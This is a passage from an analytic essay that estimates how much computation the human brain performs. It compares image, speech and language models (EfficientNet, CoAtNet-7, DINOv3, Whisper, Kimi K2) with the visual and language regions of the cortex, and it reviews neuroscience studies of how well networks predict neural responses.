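A calculation from V1's volume gives a figure inside Carlsmith's range. *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* takes human V1 to have an area of 1,470 square millimetres, a thickness of 2.5 millimetres and a density of 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. Multiplying these gives 5.5e8 neurons, or 1.1e9 if the area is for one hemisphere. V1 would hold 0.6% of the brain's neurons in the first case and 1.3% in the second.

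Carlsmith could not find a good count of the neurons in the whole visual cortex, so he uses a rough range of 1e9 to 1e10, or 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The top of the range seems high to him because it is more than half of the neurons in the entire cortex.

The bottom of the range, 1%, is a worse problem, because it is lower than the top of his range for V1 alone. He also estimates, by extrapolating from a chimpanzee, that human V2 has about 1.6 billion neurons. Adding even the smaller volume-based figure for V1 gives more than 2 billion, without any of the later areas. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, a study of how neurons are distributed across the cortex, identifies a zone of visual areas at the back of the brain that makes up 22.9% of the cortex's grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies. V1 makes up only 1.5%. If neurons in this zone were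 as dense as the cortical average, it would hold 3.7 billion of them, or 4% of the brain's total. The true share is probably higher, because V1 is unusually dense and some visual areas lie further forward, in the temporal lobe. A range of 4% to 10% fits this evidence better than 1% to 10%.

### Carlsmith's three scenarios

Carlsmith combines these figures with three pairs of guesses for p and g. The last column counts each multiply-add as two FLOPs.

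| Scenario | p | s | g | Carlsmith's result (FLOP/s) | Corrected result (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 1% to 10% | 10 | 1e13 to 1e14 | 2e13 to 2e14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 1% to 10% | 100 | 1e15 to 1e16 | 2e15 to 2e16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.3% to 3% | 1,000 | 3e16 to 3e17 | 7e16 to 7e17 |

His arithmetic is right. In the middle scenario, 1e10 FLOP/s times 100 is 1e12 FLOP/s. The network covers 1% of a region that is 1% to 10% of the brain, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain. Dividing 1e12 by those fractions gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. The high scenario starts from 1e13 FLOP/s and divides by 0.003% to 0.03%.

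The tenfold range within each row comes entirely from uncertainty about s. With the better-supported shares above, the corrected rows narrow to 2e13–5e13, 2e15–5e15 and 1.5e17–3e17. The gap between the rows, which comes from p and g, barely changes.

Only some of the inputs are measurements. F is exact once we decide how to count, r comes from experiments on people, and s is based on anatomical evidence, though that evidence is weak. Carlsmith describes his numbers for p and g as "very made-up".

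The smallest of the three values of g, a tenfold increase, allows for differences in resolution. A typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture, while a million ganglion cells feed the visual cortex, and computation grows roughly in proportion to the input. The ratio of the inputs is closer to seven than ten. The hundredfold increase is about what it takes to run BiT-L, a larger classifier that handles unfamiliar photographs better, though still imperfectly. The thousandfold increase adds another factor of ten. Carlsmith says he chose this value arbitrarily and that it is not an upper bound.

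To estimate p, he asks what share of the visual cortex's information processing goes to something like image classification while it is classifying. He argues that the share must be large enough to explain why ordinary recordings and brain scans can detect a resemblance between the features inside these networks and those that neurons respond to. This argument rules out a share as small as a billionth, but it's hard to see how it distinguishes 1% from 0.1%.

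Amodei suggested using V1 for the high scenario. Recognising an object also involves later areas, so a classifier plausibly replaces parts of those too. Assuming it replaces only part of V1 makes its share of the brain smaller and the estimate higher, which is the cautious choice when estimating how much compute would be enough.

Carlsmith concludes from the table that an estimate well above 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of the mechanistic range, requires assuming that B2 uses only about 0.1% of the FLOPs of a model that would cover just 1% of V1. He takes this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low. Counting multiply-adds properly weakens the evidence slightly, since 0.2% is now enough. More seriously, the argument works only if 1% of V1 is a pessimistic guess, and nobody has shown that it is. Carlsmith says he holds these estimates "very lightly", more so than the mechanistic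 ones.

### Finding objects costs more than naming them

An object detector, unlike a classifier, has to find every object of certain kinds, label each one and draw a box around it. Detection is at least as reasonable a stand-in for what the visual cortex does, since an animal needs to know where a predator is as well as what it is. Carlsmith points out that EfficientDet-D7, which was designed for efficiency and was then close to the best detector available, uses about 300 times as much computation per picture as EfficientNet-B2 (the published figures are 325 billion and 1.0 billion multiply-adds). Both figures use the same counting method, so the ratio is the same in FLOPs.

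Switching to D7 alone would raise the middle scenario's corrected estimate from 2e15–2e16 FLOP/s to 7e17–7e18 FLOP/s. The whole new range would be above the mechanistic range.

But D7 takes images of 1,536 by 1,536 pixels, or about 7 million numbers in colour, which is more than the number of ganglion cells. D7's compute therefore already includes the tenfold allowance for resolution in g, and applying it again would count it twice. Detection also covers more of what the visual cortex does, so p should rise. People may not be able to locate everything in a crowded scene in a tenth of a second, and if so, r should fall. Using D7 with p at 10% and g at 1 gives 7e14 to 7e15 FLOP/s, a thousand times less than the previous estimate with the same detector.

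Much of the extra computation comes from using larger pictures rather than from detection itself. The smallest detector in the family, EfficientDet-D0, is built around the classifier EfficientNet-B0, which uses 0.39 billion multiply-adds for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. D0 takes pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. These have 5.2 times as many pixels, so B0 alone would need about 2.0 billion multiply-adds for each one. The complete detector uses 2.5 billion, so the classifier accounts for about four fifths of the computation, and finding and boxing the objects accounts for the rest.

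The rest of the 300-fold difference comes from the extra computation needed for higher accuracy. Tan and colleagues score detectors by average precision, a number out of 100 that measures how well a detector finds the right objects and places boxes around them. EfficientDet-D2, which contains the same B2 classifier that Carlsmith uses, scores 43.9 with 11 billion multiply-adds. D7 scores about ten points higher, at 53.7, but uses about thirty times the computation, at 325 billion multiply-adds. We can't tell from either score how well a person would do on the same test.

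Even for a given task and accuracy, the estimate depends on the network's design. The best earlier detector in the comparison used 3,045 billion multiply-adds, over nine times as many as D7, and was less accurate. Among classifiers, Inception-v4, from 2017, matches B2's accuracy almost exactly but uses 13 times the computation. If Carlsmith had picked it, the difference in network design alone would have made every number in his table 13 times higher.

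### CoAtNet-7 as a replacement for V1

Zarncke made a second attempt in an online post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*. It uses a much larger classifier and makes no allowance for p or g. CoAtNet-7, which Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoAtNet*, presented as the most accurate ImageNet classifier of its day, labels 90.88% of pictures correctly on its first guess. It mixes convolution with attention, a method that lets every part of the picture influence every other part directly. Zarncke treats it as equal to the whole of V1, with 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons:

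**2.6e12 per picture × 10 pictures per second × (86e9 / 280e6) = 8e15 FLOP/s**

Dai and colleagues report 37 billion operations per picture for EfficientNet-B7, the same figure as Tan and Le, so they are evidently counting multiply-adds too. CoAtNet-7 therefore uses 5.2e12 FLOPs per picture, which doubles the estimate to 1.6e16.

Zarncke also lists V1 at about 1% of the brain's volume. Scaling by volume instead of neurons would give 5e15, about a third as much.

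The post estimates the compute for learning separately. It scales the 2e23 FLOPs used to train CoAtNet-7 up to the whole brain and spreads them over 18 years of life. The post reports a result of 5e16 FLOP/s, but its inputs give about 1e17. Since this is an estimate of training compute, it doesn't affect B.

Zarncke's corrected estimate of 1.6e16 falls within Carlsmith's corrected middle scenario, but the agreement means very little because the two estimates rest on different assumptions. Carlsmith takes a small network, multiplies its compute by 100 and assumes that the result covers 1% of the visual cortex. Zarncke takes CoAtNet-7, which needs about 2,600 times as much compute as Carlsmith's network, and assumes that it covers all of V1. Applying Carlsmith's 1% to CoAtNet-7 would raise the estimate to 1.6e18.

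Zarncke wanted a brain region whose whole job an algorithm could already do, but conceded at the end of the post that the visual cortex didn't qualify. The eye has about 120 million rods (the photoreceptors for dim light), while CoAtNet-7 takes in about a quarter of a million pixels. The visual cortex also combines the blurred fragments from successive eye movements into a steady picture, follows motion, and builds something like a three-dimensional model of the scene, though perhaps not in V1. Zarncke knew of no algorithm that came close to people at these tasks. Each of these differences is a reason to lower p, so by Zarncke's own account 8e15 is too low for a complete replacement.

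CoAtNet-7 may also use far more computation than it needs for the task it does perform. A smaller version, CoAtNet-3, reaches 88.52% accuracy with 114 billion multiply-adds. Dai and colleagues needed 23 times the computation and a larger set of training pictures to gain another 2.4 percentage points. Using CoAtNet-3 instead would make the corrected estimate 7e14 FLOP/s. We can't determine from the comparison with V1 which of the two accuracies to require.

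Moravec made a similar estimate in 1976, long before there were networks to measure; a comment under Zarncke's post quotes it. He assumed that visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and that it is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation on the image. With a million fibres in the optic nerve and ten images a second, this gives 1e10 simple operations per second. He later used 100 instructions per operation for the retina, and at that rate the visual system would need 1e12 instructions a second. EfficientNet-B2 uses about a fiftieth of that, and CoAtNet-7 about fifty times that. Moravec's estimate doesn't use p or g, but it depends heavily on the assumed thousand layers.

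### The calculation with a 2025 network

CoAtNet-7 dates from 2021. DINOv3, a different kind of vision model that Meta released in August 2025, learns general-purpose features from unlabelled images. Developers can then train a small network on top of these features to name objects, outline them or estimate their distance, without changing DINOv3.

The largest version has about 6.7 billion weights and divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the size that CoAtNet-7 takes, has 1,024 patches. Nearly every weight takes part in one multiply-add for each patch, so the cost is roughly

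**1,024 patches × 6.7e9 weights × 2 = 1.4e13 FLOPs per picture**

Comparisons between patches add about 5% to the computation. DINOv3 needs 1.4e14 FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. Substituting it for V1, as Zarncke did with CoAtNet-7, gives an estimate of 4e16 FLOP/s for the brain.

| Network | Task | FLOP/s at ten pictures a second | Cost relative to B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 (2019) | Classification | 2e10 | 1 |
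| EfficientDet-D2 (2019) | Detection | 2.2e11 | 11 |
| Inception-v4 (2017) | Classification | 2.6e11 | 13 |
| EfficientDet-D7 (2019) | Detection | 6.5e12 | 325 |
| CoAtNet-7 (2021) | Classification | 5.2e13 | 2,600 |
| DINOv3, largest version (2025) | General-purpose features | 1.4e14 | 7,000 |

The estimate from DINOv3 is less than three times the one from CoAtNet-7, which is a small change for this method. DINOv3 makes more difference by strengthening the case for a high p. B2 can only classify, so a sceptic can fairly say that it does a tiny part of the visual cortex's work. DINOv3's features support several visual tasks at once, and most of the computation is shared between them. If we assume that DINOv3 covers 10% of the visual cortex and that the visual cortex makes up 4% to 10% of the brain, and keep g at 1, the estimate is 1.4e16 to 3.5e16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's low scenario uses the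 same p, but its estimate is several hundred times lower because it starts from a network that needs far less computation.

However, size alone doesn't justify a higher p. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* compared more than 600 networks and found that larger ones made choices more like those of primates, but the similarity between their internal activity and that of real neurons levelled off.

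### How the errors combine

The formula multiplies and divides its factors, so their errors add up on a logarithmic scale. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or one step on that scale. Suppose p, s and g are each uncertain by one order of magnitude, in the sense of a standard deviation, and that the errors are independent. Some of them will then partly cancel. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares:

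**√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.7 orders of magnitude**

If the three errors are independent, the estimate could be off by a factor of about 54 in either direction. Around 6e15 FLOP/s, the centre of the corrected middle scenario, that gives a range from about 1e14 to 3e17 FLOP/s. If all three errors go in the same direction, the estimate could be off by a factor of 1,000, which would put the answer as low as 6e12 or as high as 6e18 FLOP/s.

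Carlsmith's low scenario combines a high p with a low g, and his high scenario does the opposite, so both assume that the errors in p and g push B in the same direction. There is some reason to expect this, since someone impressed by image classifiers will probably believe both that they do a good share of what the visual cortex does and that they do it nearly as well as people. Both beliefs lower the estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, measured by the direction in which they push B, the combined uncertainty is 2.4 orders of magnitude.

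Errors in where we draw the region's border should cancel, because classification's share of the brain is p times s. If we widen the region from V1 to the whole visual cortex, s goes up and p should go down to match. Carlsmith doesn't always make this adjustment. He uses 1% of V1 in one scenario and 1% of the whole visual cortex in another, which are different guesses about how much of the brain the same task occupies.

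A broader task, such as following moving objects as well as naming them, raises both p, the share of the region's work that the network represents, and g, the amount by which today's network would have to grow. Since B depends on g divided by p, the two changes have opposite effects on B. Choosing the task first and then setting both numbers for that task will produce smaller errors than picking them separately.

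Better anatomy would narrow the range only a little. If neuroscientists counted every neuron in the visual cortex and so knew s exactly, the combined uncertainty, assuming independent errors, would fall from 1.7 orders of magnitude to 1.4. Estimating p and g to within a factor of three each would reduce it to 1.2, even with s left as it is.

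## Speech, sound and language

Networks can also transcribe speech and translate text. People do both jobs for a living, so it is easier to say what human performance looks like than it is for naming the object in a picture. It is harder to say how much of the brain these jobs take up. Carlsmith lists three earlier estimates of this kind, which he says he has not vetted. In the terms of the formula, they are:

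| Source | Task | Running cost, F × r (FLOP/s) | Share of the brain, p × s | B (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler (2019) | Speech recognition | 1e9 | 0.1% | 1e12 |
| Drexler (2019) | Translation | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Locating sounds | 1e11 | 0.1% | 1e14 |

All three set the performance multiplier g at 1, so they assume that the system already matches people at its task.

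### Drexler on speech and translation

In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler uses a single fraction that plays the same role as p × s. It is the fraction of the brain's "immediate neural activity" that a task would need. Immediate neural activity is the activity the brain could apply to a task at a given moment, excluding what goes into forming long-term memories. The fraction compares the activity neurons would need to do exactly what the machine does with the activity of the whole brain at that moment, when the person may also be looking around, moving and thinking. It is hypothetical, because no part of the brain does exactly what the machine does.

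Drexler argues that we can put limits on this fraction even though we can't measure it. For the early stages of vision, he thinks a figure above 10% or below 0.1% would be hard to defend. He compares the brain with a 1e15 FLOP/s machine, equivalent to a computer that sold for about $150,000 in 2017. Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser, needs about 1e9 FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker, which is a millionth of that machine's capacity. The brain therefore needs more than 1e15 FLOP/s only if recognising speech takes less than a millionth of its activity. A millionth of the brain's neurons is about 86,000, which seems too few for the task.

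His own guess for speech recognition is much larger than a millionth of the brain. He puts the relevant auditory and language cortex at more than 1% of the brain and supposes that recognising speech takes 10% of that cortex. Because 1% is a minimum, the resulting estimate of 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain is a ceiling, if the 10% is right. For translation, he uses Google's neural system from 2016 and assumes that the same task takes up to 1% of the brain's activity. This share is meant to cover vocabulary, syntax and idiom but not broader understanding. If 1% is the upper limit, the resulting estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s is a floor.

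He bases these fractions on the volume of cortex involved and ignores that areas busy with a task are more active than idle ones. Allowing for this would raise the fractions and lower the estimates.

The translation estimate also assumes an oddly high speed of one sentence per second, which Drexler calls human-like. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a 20-word sentence takes eight seconds, so an interpreter who keeps pace with a speaker is about eight times slower. At the interpreter's speed, the network would need about 1.3e10 FLOP/s, and the estimate for the brain would fall to about 1e12 FLOP/s, the same as for speech.

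The speech estimate, on the other hand, goes up with a better recogniser. OpenAI's Whisper, from 2022, copes with a much wider range of accents, languages and background noise than Deep Speech 2. It takes in 30 seconds of audio at a time, divided into 1,500 steps, and passes each step through about 630 million weights:

**1,500 steps × 6.3e8 weights × 2 = 1.9e12 FLOPs**

Comparing the steps with one another and writing out the text bring the total to about 2.7e12 FLOP, or 9e10 FLOP/s, which is 90 times Drexler's figure for Deep Speech 2. If speech recognition still takes 0.1% of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain rises from 1e12 to 9e13 FLOP/s. It would exceed 1e15 FLOP/s if speech recognition used the activity of fewer than about 8 million neurons. There is still a margin for error, but it is much smaller than before.

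### Kurzweil on locating sounds

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his estimate on the work of Lloyd Watts, an engineer who built software models of the human auditory system. One use of the software was to separate the voices in a conference call and work out where each one came from. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 1e11 calculations per second, and Kurzweil took the brain regions responsible to be at least 0.1% of the brain.

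Watts's model is a different kind of evidence from a trained network. According to Kurzweil in Edge's *THE INTELLIGENT UNIVERSE*, Watts modelled about 15 auditory regions from data on their neurons and wiring, then compared the model's performance with human hearing. Kurzweil thought the match was at least reasonably accurate. The computation such a model needs depends partly on how much biological detail its designer copies, which is the usual difficulty with the mechanistic method. It is also unclear to what extent the 1e11 figure describes a finished system. In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, Watts (2007) recalls arguing four years earlier that scientists knew enough to *begin* building a realistic model that runs in real time.

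The 0.1% figure is no more certain. One of the main cues to a sound's direction is the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears, and the brain starts comparing these times in the brainstem, well before the signals reach the cortex. Any estimate of the share that counts only auditory cortex therefore leaves out some of the tissue that locates sounds. Including that tissue would make the share larger and bring the computing estimate below 1e14.

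### Language models and the language areas

Large language models made a broader comparison possible because they can hold a conversation as well as translate. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. In 2022 two AI researchers, Jacob Cannell and Beren Millidge, independently compared these models with the parts of the cortex that handle language. Both concluded that the best models were already about the same size as those parts.

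Millidge compared the number of weights in language models with the number of synapses in the brain's language regions, which he took to be Broca's area and Wernicke's area. These cover three of the roughly fifty regions on a standard map of the cortex, or about 6%. Assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron, he estimated that they have 400 to 700 million neurons and 400 to 700 billion synapses. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time, had 540 billion weights. Millidge thought it was about right that the two numbers were similar, since language models were much better than people at some things and much worse at others.

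His arithmetic is slightly off. Six percent of the cortex's 16 billion neurons is 960 million, so the language areas would have nearly a trillion synapses, which is still within the tenfold error he allowed. A more serious worry is that the agreement doesn't extend to hearing or vision. By the same reasoning, Millidge estimated that the auditory cortex has 700 billion to a trillion synapses, but Whisper, with around 1.5 billion weights, transcribes speech about as well as people do. For vision he found a gap of three or four orders of magnitude. He suggested that the brain might be inefficient at these tasks, or might do far more with sound and images than the networks do. Either explanation could also apply to language, in which case the match there is partly luck.

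Cannell compared the brain's total computation over a lifetime with the total computation used to train language models. He estimated that the whole brain performs the equivalent of 1e16 FLOP/s, or about 1e25 FLOPs over 30 years, and attributed a tenth of this, 1e24, to the language areas. Training took 3e23 FLOPs for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 6e23 for DeepMind's Chinchilla, both close to his estimate for the language areas.

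The figure for the brain comes from counting synapses and the figure for the model is the compute used to train it, so this isn't a functional estimate. The result also depends heavily on which operations are counted. Cannell's 1e16 includes the operations that an ordinary chip would waste on connections that are silent at any given moment. In a later discussion he left these out and put the language areas at about 1e22 FLOPs over a lifetime. By that count, GPT-3 had used 30 times as much computation as the language areas, rather than a third as much.

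### Byrnes's objections

That discussion took place under a post by Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compares the cost of running GPT-3 with the cost of running the brain, which is closer to what the functional method needs. He supposes that at least 10% of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model. His list of areas is wider than Millidge's and includes parts of the temporal lobe, the angular gyrus and the prefrontal cortex. With the whole cortex at 1e14 FLOP/s, his own upper limit from counting synaptic events, and a thought lasting 0.3 seconds, one thought takes

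**1e14 × 10% × 0.3 = 3e12 FLOPs**

Byrnes estimates that GPT-3 uses 3e11 FLOPs for something comparable, a tenth as many. He describes this as a forward and a backward pass through the network, but the forward pass alone takes about that many. The backward pass is part of training and would bring the total to about 1e12. Only the forward pass matters here, so this doesn't change his conclusion. In the formula, 3e11 FLOPs every 0.3 seconds is 1e12 FLOP/s, and dividing by 10% gives 1e13 FLOP/s for the brain.

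One pass through GPT-3 may not amount to a thought, since it produces only one token, about three quarters of an English word. If a typical thought takes ten tokens, GPT-3's advantage disappears.

Cannell holds that the brain's language areas and language models compute mostly the same thing in different forms. The brain's version is much larger but sparse, so only a small part of it is active at once, while a model like GPT-3 is compact and uses all its weights for every token. Cannell expects the brain's form to need less computation per thought. Byrnes replied that the brain should then get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, but he estimated that it gets less. Cannell answered that the two come out roughly even with different but equally reasonable inputs, and that the brain needs perhaps a hundredth of the training data. The uncertainties are too large to support a more precise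 conclusion than "roughly even".

They also disagreed about what makes people more capable than GPT-3. Cannell thought scale was a large part of it. Byrnes thinks the main human advantage is the ability to work out how to do unfamiliar things, and that this comes from how the brain learns, not from how much it has stored. If he is right, a language model could have all the knowledge stored in the brain's language areas and still be unable to do part of what they do.

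### Can language models predict brain activity?

Cannell called it "uncontroversial" that language models and the brain's language areas do mostly the same computations, and cited brain recordings in support. In such experiments, researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to sentences, and give the same sentences to a model. They fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the activity inside the model, then test it on sentences they held back. Most of these studies examine the language network, a set of areas mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to both spoken and written language.

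*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank, Tuckute and colleagues, 2021) tested 43 models in this way. The best model predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in brain responses to sentences, about twice the share that networks had predicted in monkey V1. Models that predicted the next word better generally predicted brain responses better, though even untrained networks did fairly well.

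GPT-2 XL, one of the best performers, has 1.5 billion weights and uses about 3e9 FLOPs per token. At the speed of speech, it would need 1e10 FLOP/s. If it could really replace the language areas, and if these are about 1% of the brain, the whole brain would need only 1e12 FLOP/s.

But the score doesn't show that it could. Much of the data comes from fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen over several seconds in small blocks of tissue, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. A model can predict a block's average activity without computing what the individual neurons compute. Predicting a ganglion cell's spikes is a far stricter test, and Baccus thought that even on that test a good score could hide an important failure.

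The score itself is also in doubt. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same datasets. Earlier studies had often divided the sentences at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage were in both the fitting set and the test set. Brain activity drifts slowly, so recordings for neighbouring sentences look alike whatever the sentences say. Feghhi and colleagues found that a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. When they kept passages together, the length and position of sentences, along with fixed representations of individual words, explained most of what a trained model could predict. Idan Blank, a main author of the 2021 study, also worked on this one.

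There is still evidence that the resemblance is real. Tuckute, Sathe, Srikant and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used a GPT model to pick out new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses. They then showed these sentences to people who had not taken part in the earlier recordings, and the responses were strong or weak as predicted. Drift in the original recordings can't explain that result.

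If larger models keep predicting the brain better, a small model is presumably missing something, and the estimate should use a large one. The evidence is mixed. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) found that predictions of brain activity improved steadily from 125 million weights to 30 billion, with each doubling in size adding about the same amount, but the total gain was only about 15% for a model 240 times as large. *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* (Gao, Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that the match improved with size, up to 65 billion weights.

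AlKhamissi, Tuckute, Tang and colleagues (2025) found instead, in *From Language to Cognition*, that a model's size did not reliably predict its match to the brain once they controlled for its number of internal features. Larger models have more of these features, which gives the fitting formula more inputs. They followed eight sizes of model through training and found that the match to the brain rose along with the models' grasp of grammar and other rules of language. The match was less closely tied to knowledge of the world and reasoning, which kept improving later in training. They also found that no model yet comes close to the ceiling on a stricter set of tests, so the nearly perfect scores of 2021 seem to be partly due to easy tests.

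Byrnes argues more generally that similar activity doesn't prove that a network and a brain region work the same way. Suppose the visual cortex were exactly a convolutional network, but scientists had only ever thought of fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They would train one, find similar features in similar layers, and wrongly announce that the visual cortex was a fully connected network. Most experiments that compare activity would not reveal the mistake. The functional method doesn't need the model and the brain to work alike, but the point still matters for p, because similar activity is often the only evidence that a model does any given share of a region's work.

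### An illustration with Kimi K2

The following calculation, which uses the language model Kimi K2, is an illustration, not a serious estimate. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the model's weights in July 2025. There are about a trillion of them, which happens to match the corrected number of synapses in Millidge's estimate for the language areas. But the model consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token, about 32 billion weights in all. Drexler compared this kind of design to the brain, where different tasks activate different tissue.

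Each active weight takes part in one multiply-add per token, so F is 2 × 3.2e10 = 6.4e10 FLOPs. (This leaves out the cost of looking back over earlier text, which is small in a short conversation.) Speech at 150 words a minute is about 3.3 tokens a second, so the running cost is

**6.4e10 × 3.3 = 2.1e11 FLOP/s**

Millidge's areas contain 960 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 1.1%. Cannell's figure for the share of the brain is 10%. The table sets p and g to 1 and includes two older models for comparison.

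| Model | Weights used per token | Running cost (FLOP/s) | B with a 1.1% share | B with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 2.1e11 | 1.9e13 | 2.1e12 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 1.2e12 | 1.1e14 | 1.2e13 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 3.6e12 | 3.3e14 | 3.6e13 |

Kimi K2 is a much better model than either of the others, so the higher figures reflect less efficient designs, not a harder task. The speed of speech is a convenient choice for r, but using reading speed, around 250 words a minute, would raise every figure by two thirds. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer may use thousands of tokens for a single reply, so the speed of speech would badly understate the computation they need.

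The weakest assumption is that Kimi K2 does the same job as the language areas. It also writes software, solves mathematical problems and stores more facts than any person knows. The brain does most of this outside the language areas. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, point out that some people who have lost almost all their language through brain damage can still do arithmetic and play chess. Some of Kimi K2's computation therefore replaces other areas too, so the model should be compared with a larger share of the brain. If it stood in for a third of the cortex, or about 6% of the brain's neurons, the estimate would fall to about 3e12 FLOP/s.

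In other ways, Kimi K2 does less than the language areas. Broca's area helps plan the movements of speech, while Kimi K2 handles only text. The language areas also keep learning throughout life, and from far less material. Millidge calculated that someone who read nonstop for 80 years would read only about 10 billion words, a tiny fraction of a modern language model's training data. If much of the tissue in the language areas is needed to learn from so little material, a model with fixed weights replaces only part of what they do. With p at 10%, the estimate based on Millidge's areas would rise to about 2e14 FLOP/s.

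## Whether the network does what the brain region does

The coverage share p is the fraction of a region's work that the network's task represents. It has been a guess in every estimate except the retina's. Visual cortex is the best place to check such guesses, because neuroscientists have compared its neurons with the units in vision networks for more than a decade.

### How well classifiers predict visual neurons

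To compare a network with a brain region, researchers usually start with a network trained only to name objects. They show the same pictures to the network and to a monkey, then predict each recorded neuron's response from a weighted sum of the network's internal features.

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues used a deep network to predict neural responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the visual sequence. According to Carlsmith, the network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it predicted responses in V4, an earlier stage, better than the top layer did, with 51.7%. So the order of the network's layers roughly matches the order of the brain areas, although nobody had trained the network to imitate neurons.

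In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) asked whether the networks' features are as useful for recognising objects as the neurons' activity. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex while monkeys looked at 1,960 pictures of objects such as cars, fruit and animals, in varied poses and against unrelated backgrounds. Then they trained the same kind of simple classifier on the recordings and on the network features, after matching the number of features and the amount of noise. The best networks did as well as the neurons, but the experiment did not show whether the two work in a similar way.

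For V1, the main evidence comes from Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*. They showed two monkeys 1,450 greyscale photographs and four artificial textures made from each photograph, with each image shown for 60 milliseconds. They then predicted V1 responses using features from VGG-19, a classifier with 16 convolutional layers. Its fifth layer predicted them best, giving the 51.6% mentioned earlier, compared with 31% for its first layer. The network trained directly on the recordings needed all the data to reach its 49.8%, while the classifier's features did as well with a fifth of the data.

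To calculate these percentages, researchers show each picture several times. The variance among a neuron's responses to the same picture, averaged over all the pictures, is the noise variance N. Subtracting N from the total variance V leaves the explainable variance. If E is the model's mean squared error on new pictures, then

**share of explainable variance predicted = 1 − (E − N) / (V − N)**

Even a perfect model would have an error of N, so the formula subtracts N from E as well. For example, if V is 10 and N is 7, the explainable variance is 3, and a model with an E of 8.5 predicts half of it. The estimate of N is rough, because one monkey saw each picture only twice and the other saw each one four times.

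In 2019, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues ran a more demanding test of a network. They used it to design artificial images that should make chosen sites in V4 fire strongly, then showed the images to monkeys. Carlsmith reports that the images made the sites fire above naturally occurring levels. A network that had only learned coincidental patterns in ordinary photographs would probably have failed this test.

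### What else happens in visual cortex

The noise variance N includes all variation in a neuron's response between repeated showings of the same picture. Some of this is randomness in the spiking, but some may be the neuron responding to something other than the picture. In the V1 neurons that Cadena and colleagues analysed, the picture accounted for only 28.5% of the variance on average. The rest counts as noise, even if the animal uses some of it.

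In mice, some of the remaining variance comes from movement. Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed mice ImageNet pictures while the mice moved as they liked. The same V1 neurons carried signals about both the pictures and the movements. Aman Saleem and colleagues had mice run down a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places. A purely visual neuron would respond equally in both places, but V1 neurons responded differently depending on where the mouse apparently thought it was.

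V1 also responds to things that never reach the eye. Edmund Chong and colleagues showed people a striped pattern that jumped between two orientations and so seemed to rotate. Brain scans of V1 showed activity matching the orientation in between, which had never appeared on the screen. An ordinary image classifier doesn't fill in missing frames like this.

This kind of filling-in may depend on feedback from later areas, and the V1 experiment on monkeys was a poor test of feedback. Cadena and colleagues showed each picture for 60 milliseconds to fit in as many as possible. As they note, feedback takes time to start, so the recordings captured mainly the first sweep of signals from the eye. Their score therefore covers a brief part of V1's response to small grey pictures.

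The estimate also leaves out learning. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019), Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, guesses that learning takes the brain about as much compute as processing does. If so, including it would only double the estimate. But he also thinks learning could account for most of the brain's computing needs, because the brain may have to update itself every few milliseconds.

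Kording objects more broadly to the idea that each area has one simple job. He says that researchers who look for any signal that matters to an animal find it everywhere, and that rewards explain more of the variance in the primary motor cortex than movement does. The largest test of this so far is from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that ran the same experiment in 12 laboratories. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) report recordings from 621,733 neurons (some of them small clusters that the software couldn't separate) in 279 brain areas of 139 mice. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Correct turns earned water, and wrong ones brought a burst of noise and a short wait.

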